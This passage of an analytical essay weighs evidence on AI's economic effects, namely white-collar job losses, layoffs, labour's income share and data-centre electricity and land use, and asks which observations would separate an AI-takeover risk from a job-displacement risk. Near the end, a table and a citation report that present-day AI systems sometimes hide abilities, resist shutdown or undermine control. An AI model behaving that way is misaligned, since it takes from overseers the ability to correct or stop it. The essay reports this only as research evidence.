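American office work has grown in value while employing fewer people. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports on a group of white-collar industries that produce more than 40 per cent of the country's output. Employment in these industries peaked in November 2022 and had fallen by 1.9 per cent by early 2026, while private employment elsewhere rose by 4.1 per cent. In the 2010s, they added an average of 569,000 jobs a year.

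OpenAI released ChatGPT in the month of the peak, but companies could hardly have reorganised around it within weeks. Interest rates were rising quickly at the time, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). They attributed the gap to hires that companies never made, and named AI as a possible cause. The size of the gap depends on whether the old trend would have continued without AI, which nobody can observe.

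The effect on layoffs looks milder. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers usually lay off more than 1.5 million. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or avoid mentioning it, and the count doesn't include people they decided not to hire. Goldman also estimates that building data centres has added 319,000 jobs above trend.

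Unemployment was only 4.0 per cent in November 2026, although hiring had stalled. An MIT analysis described in IBTimes UK's *MIT Report Finds That AI Isn't Killing Jobs, It's Reorganizing Them* found no strong evidence that AI had caused widespread unemployment. Some occupations exposed to AI had lower unemployment than less exposed ones. This is good evidence that mass displacement has not begun, but weaker evidence about bargaining power, because an accountant who becomes a delivery driver still counts as employed.

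Labour's share of income is a more direct measure. In American business outside farming, it fell from more than 60 per cent around 2000 to about 54 per cent in 2025, according to official statistics. The fall fits the displacement argument, but most of it came before 2022, so globalisation, market power and older kinds of automation must explain much of it. The figure also leaves out income from shares and pensions, which could compensate some workers for lower pay.

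Better employment data may not settle the argument, because part of the disagreement is about what happens after jobs are lost. Koçak and colleagues compared what OpenAI's Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio have said about work. Both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will go to a few people and whether the labour market will correct itself without government help.

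### Electricity and land

The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's total, and expected this to more than double by 2030. The effect on prices is clearest where data centres cluster. PJM, the grid operator for 13 eastern American states and Washington, DC, pays power stations to be available when demand is high. The price it pays them rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to about $270 for 2025–26, and its independent market monitor named data centres as the main reason.

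This is a small, real example of machines and households competing for the same resource. But the payment is only part of an electricity bill, PJM had also changed its auction rules, and high prices encourage companies to build power stations. The fourth claim holds only if prices keep rising because supply cannot expand.

Land is much further from that point. Solar farms supplying all the electricity that data centres used in 2024 would cover roughly 4,000 square kilometres, about one four-thousandth of the area of the world's cropland. If demand grew by 15 per cent a year, as the agency's forecast implies, the farms would cover an area equal to a tenth of all cropland in a little over 40 years. At 30 per cent a year, they would reach that size in about 23 years. The growth rate of machines' demand therefore matters more for displacement than how large that demand is now. However, companies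 could build many of these farms in deserts or use other sources of power, and Jedlička objects to this kind of extrapolation because many past trends have reversed.

### Which observations would favour one model?

Most labour figures do little to distinguish takeover from displacement, because both begin with AI that can do people's work. Suppose a fall in white-collar employment is 90 per cent likely if displacement is the main danger, and 70 per cent likely if takeover is. After seeing such a fall, someone who started out thinking the two equally likely should raise their estimate for displacement only to 56 per cent. An observation that is expected under one model but not the other would be more useful.

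| Observation | If takeover is the main danger | If displacement is the main danger |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems hide abilities or resist shutdown** | Expected | Not needed |
| **Systems obey their owners, yet wages keep falling behind output** | Not needed | Expected |
| **Companies lose customers whenever people overrule AI** | Not needed | Expected |
| **Basic goods become less affordable as output soars** | Not expected before the seizure | Expected |
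| **A country reverses automation at little cost** | Says little about hidden aims | Strong evidence against it |

There is already some evidence for the first row. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that, in certain scenarios, present-day systems use what limited ability they have to undermine control. This supports one part of the takeover argument but doesn't show that such systems could take over. The evidence for the third row is only anecdotal so far.

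Kulveit and co-authors propose tracking AI's share of economic output, its part in major corporate decisions, how much culture it produces, and its use in lawmaking and the courts. EconoTimes points out that they don't specify how high these figures would have to go before anyone should act. All four would also rise if aligned AI were serving people well, so they need to be paired with a measure of whether people can still change course. Governments could test this by experiment. For example, a tax office or hospital could run without its AI systems for a week each year to see whether doing so was getting harder.
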